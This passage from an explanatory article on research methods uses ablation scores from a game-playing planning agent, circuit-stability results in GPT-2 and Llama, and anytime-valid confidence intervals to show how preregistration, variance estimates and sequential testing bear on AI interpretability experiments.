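Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data, which leaves less room for such choices. Reveron-Fonseca tested the final hypotheses on 64 new maps that stayed sealed until the analysis was fixed. The software blocked reopening them for a different analysis. Reveron-Fonseca labelled comparisons added after seeing some of the results "exploratory" and gave no verdict on them.

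Preregistration can make mistakes easier to trace, though it doesn't prevent them. After the first experiment with the connectome agents, Park discovered that the random noise in their heading did not average to zero, so it pushed every agent to one side. Park corrected the noise and ran the comparison again. The dated plans show which results came before the correction.

### Did Pac-Man improve without its observations?

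*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan their moves while a game continues around them. A small network called the gate decides whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. It receives the game observation, the time, features from the planner's network, and the planner's estimate of how well the game is going. The researchers set each of these inputs to zero in turn, without changing the planner or the game. Their published table gives the average score for each ablation, along with the intact gate's score from the paper's main experiment.

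| Input set to zero | Pac-Man | Tetris | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 2370 | 45.6 | 16.54 |
| None (ablation study) | 2245.6 | 44.0 | 15.18 |
| Observation | 2379.2 | 34.4 | 14.92 |
| Time | 1571.2 | 37.6 | 15.94 |
| Planner features | 1812.6 | 33.2 | 15.66 |
| Value estimate | 2189.8 | 44.0 | 16.14 |

Removing the observation raised the Pac-Man score by 133.6 points, or about 6 per cent, but this gain could easily be chance. The two scores for the intact gate differ by almost as much, 124.4 points. Muppidi and colleagues also report no standard errors, numbers of episodes or tests for the ablations, so the gain is weak evidence that the observation was distracting the gate.

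The number of episodes needed depends on how much scores vary between episodes. If Pac-Man scores had a standard deviation of 1,000 (an invented figure), 100 unpaired episodes per condition would give the difference a standard error of 141, which is larger than the gain of 133.6. Detecting a true gain of that size would take about 880 episodes per condition. Running both versions from the same starting conditions could reduce that number.

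The Snake results are all doubtful by the same check, because every change is smaller than the gap of 1.36 between the two intact scores. The Tetris losses are more likely to be real, because removing the observation, the time or the planner features lowered the score by 6.4 to 10.8 points, while the gap between intact scores was 1.6. In Pac-Man, the score fell by 30 per cent without the time and 19 per cent without the planner features, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the Pac-Man gate was relatively robust to removing any single input. Comparing two intact scores is only a rough check, because two runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The scores are also averaged over episodes, so they don't show whether a gate trained from a new seed would use its inputs in the same way.

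### How much do effects inside a network vary?

Variation between inputs also affects research on internal channels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched each connection in GPT-2 small separately and recorded the effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a faster, gradient-based estimate of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

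The exact effects vary, but averaging over many prompts keeps the error small. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. The variation becomes a problem when an algorithm uses the averages to decide which connections belong to a circuit, because a small change in an average can move a connection across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters by resampling the prompts 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which is roughly the overlap between two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14. When they generated new sets of prompts instead, the average was 0.790. This second figure is probably a better guide to whether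 another researcher would find the same circuit, because resampling repeats some prompts and leaves others out. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

Search settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, two versions of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about choosing a later year. The circuits shared only about three connections. Their different sizes explain part of the mismatch, since the overlap index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. Redundancy could explain why such different circuits performed similarly, as it did for the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues.

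The spread of an ablated agent's drops in score can be as informative as the average drop. A robot that scores 10 points lower on average without its camera may do slightly worse in every world, or it may fail completely in a tenth of them.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Experimenters often watch results come in and stop once an effect looks convincing, which makes false alarms more likely. If someone applies an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent.

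Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapted a type of interval that stays valid however often the experimenter checks. It applies to scores between 0 and 1, such as success or the share of a behaviour that patching restores. For a sample size fixed in advance, a standard interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/α)/(2*n*))

where α is the accepted risk of error. To allow continuous checking, the experimenter replaces α with a smaller value at each check:

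αₙ = 6α/(π²*n*²)

These values add up to α over an unlimited number of checks, so the total risk stays within the limit. At α = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the fixed interval is ±0.043 and the continuous one is ±0.095, so being able to stop at any time makes the interval more than twice as wide.

Asiaee also used a method that gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the results will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every value against which the gambler has less than 20 units.

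Asiaee tested a circuit of 13 attention heads that helps GPT-2 small identify the right person in a sentence. Restoring the heads' normal activity recovered, on average, 97.2 per cent of the model's usual preference for the correct name. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true figure was at least 90 per cent, while the simpler formula needed 1,875. In a test on an image network, Asiaee repeated an experiment 500 times, checking after every ten results. The 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 per cent of the repetitions.

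The intervals describe how one fixed network behaves over many inputs and interventions, so they can't show how a network trained from another seed would behave. An experimenter could instead count each agent as one observation, but with 20 agents the simpler continuous interval would be ±0.50, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. The betting method also needs a fair number of samples. It took 64 to establish 90 per cent agreement in Asiaee's image network, even when the network was compared with an identical copy of itself. Continuous checking therefore suits episodes, which usually take little compute, while the number of agents is better fixed in advance by a power calculation.
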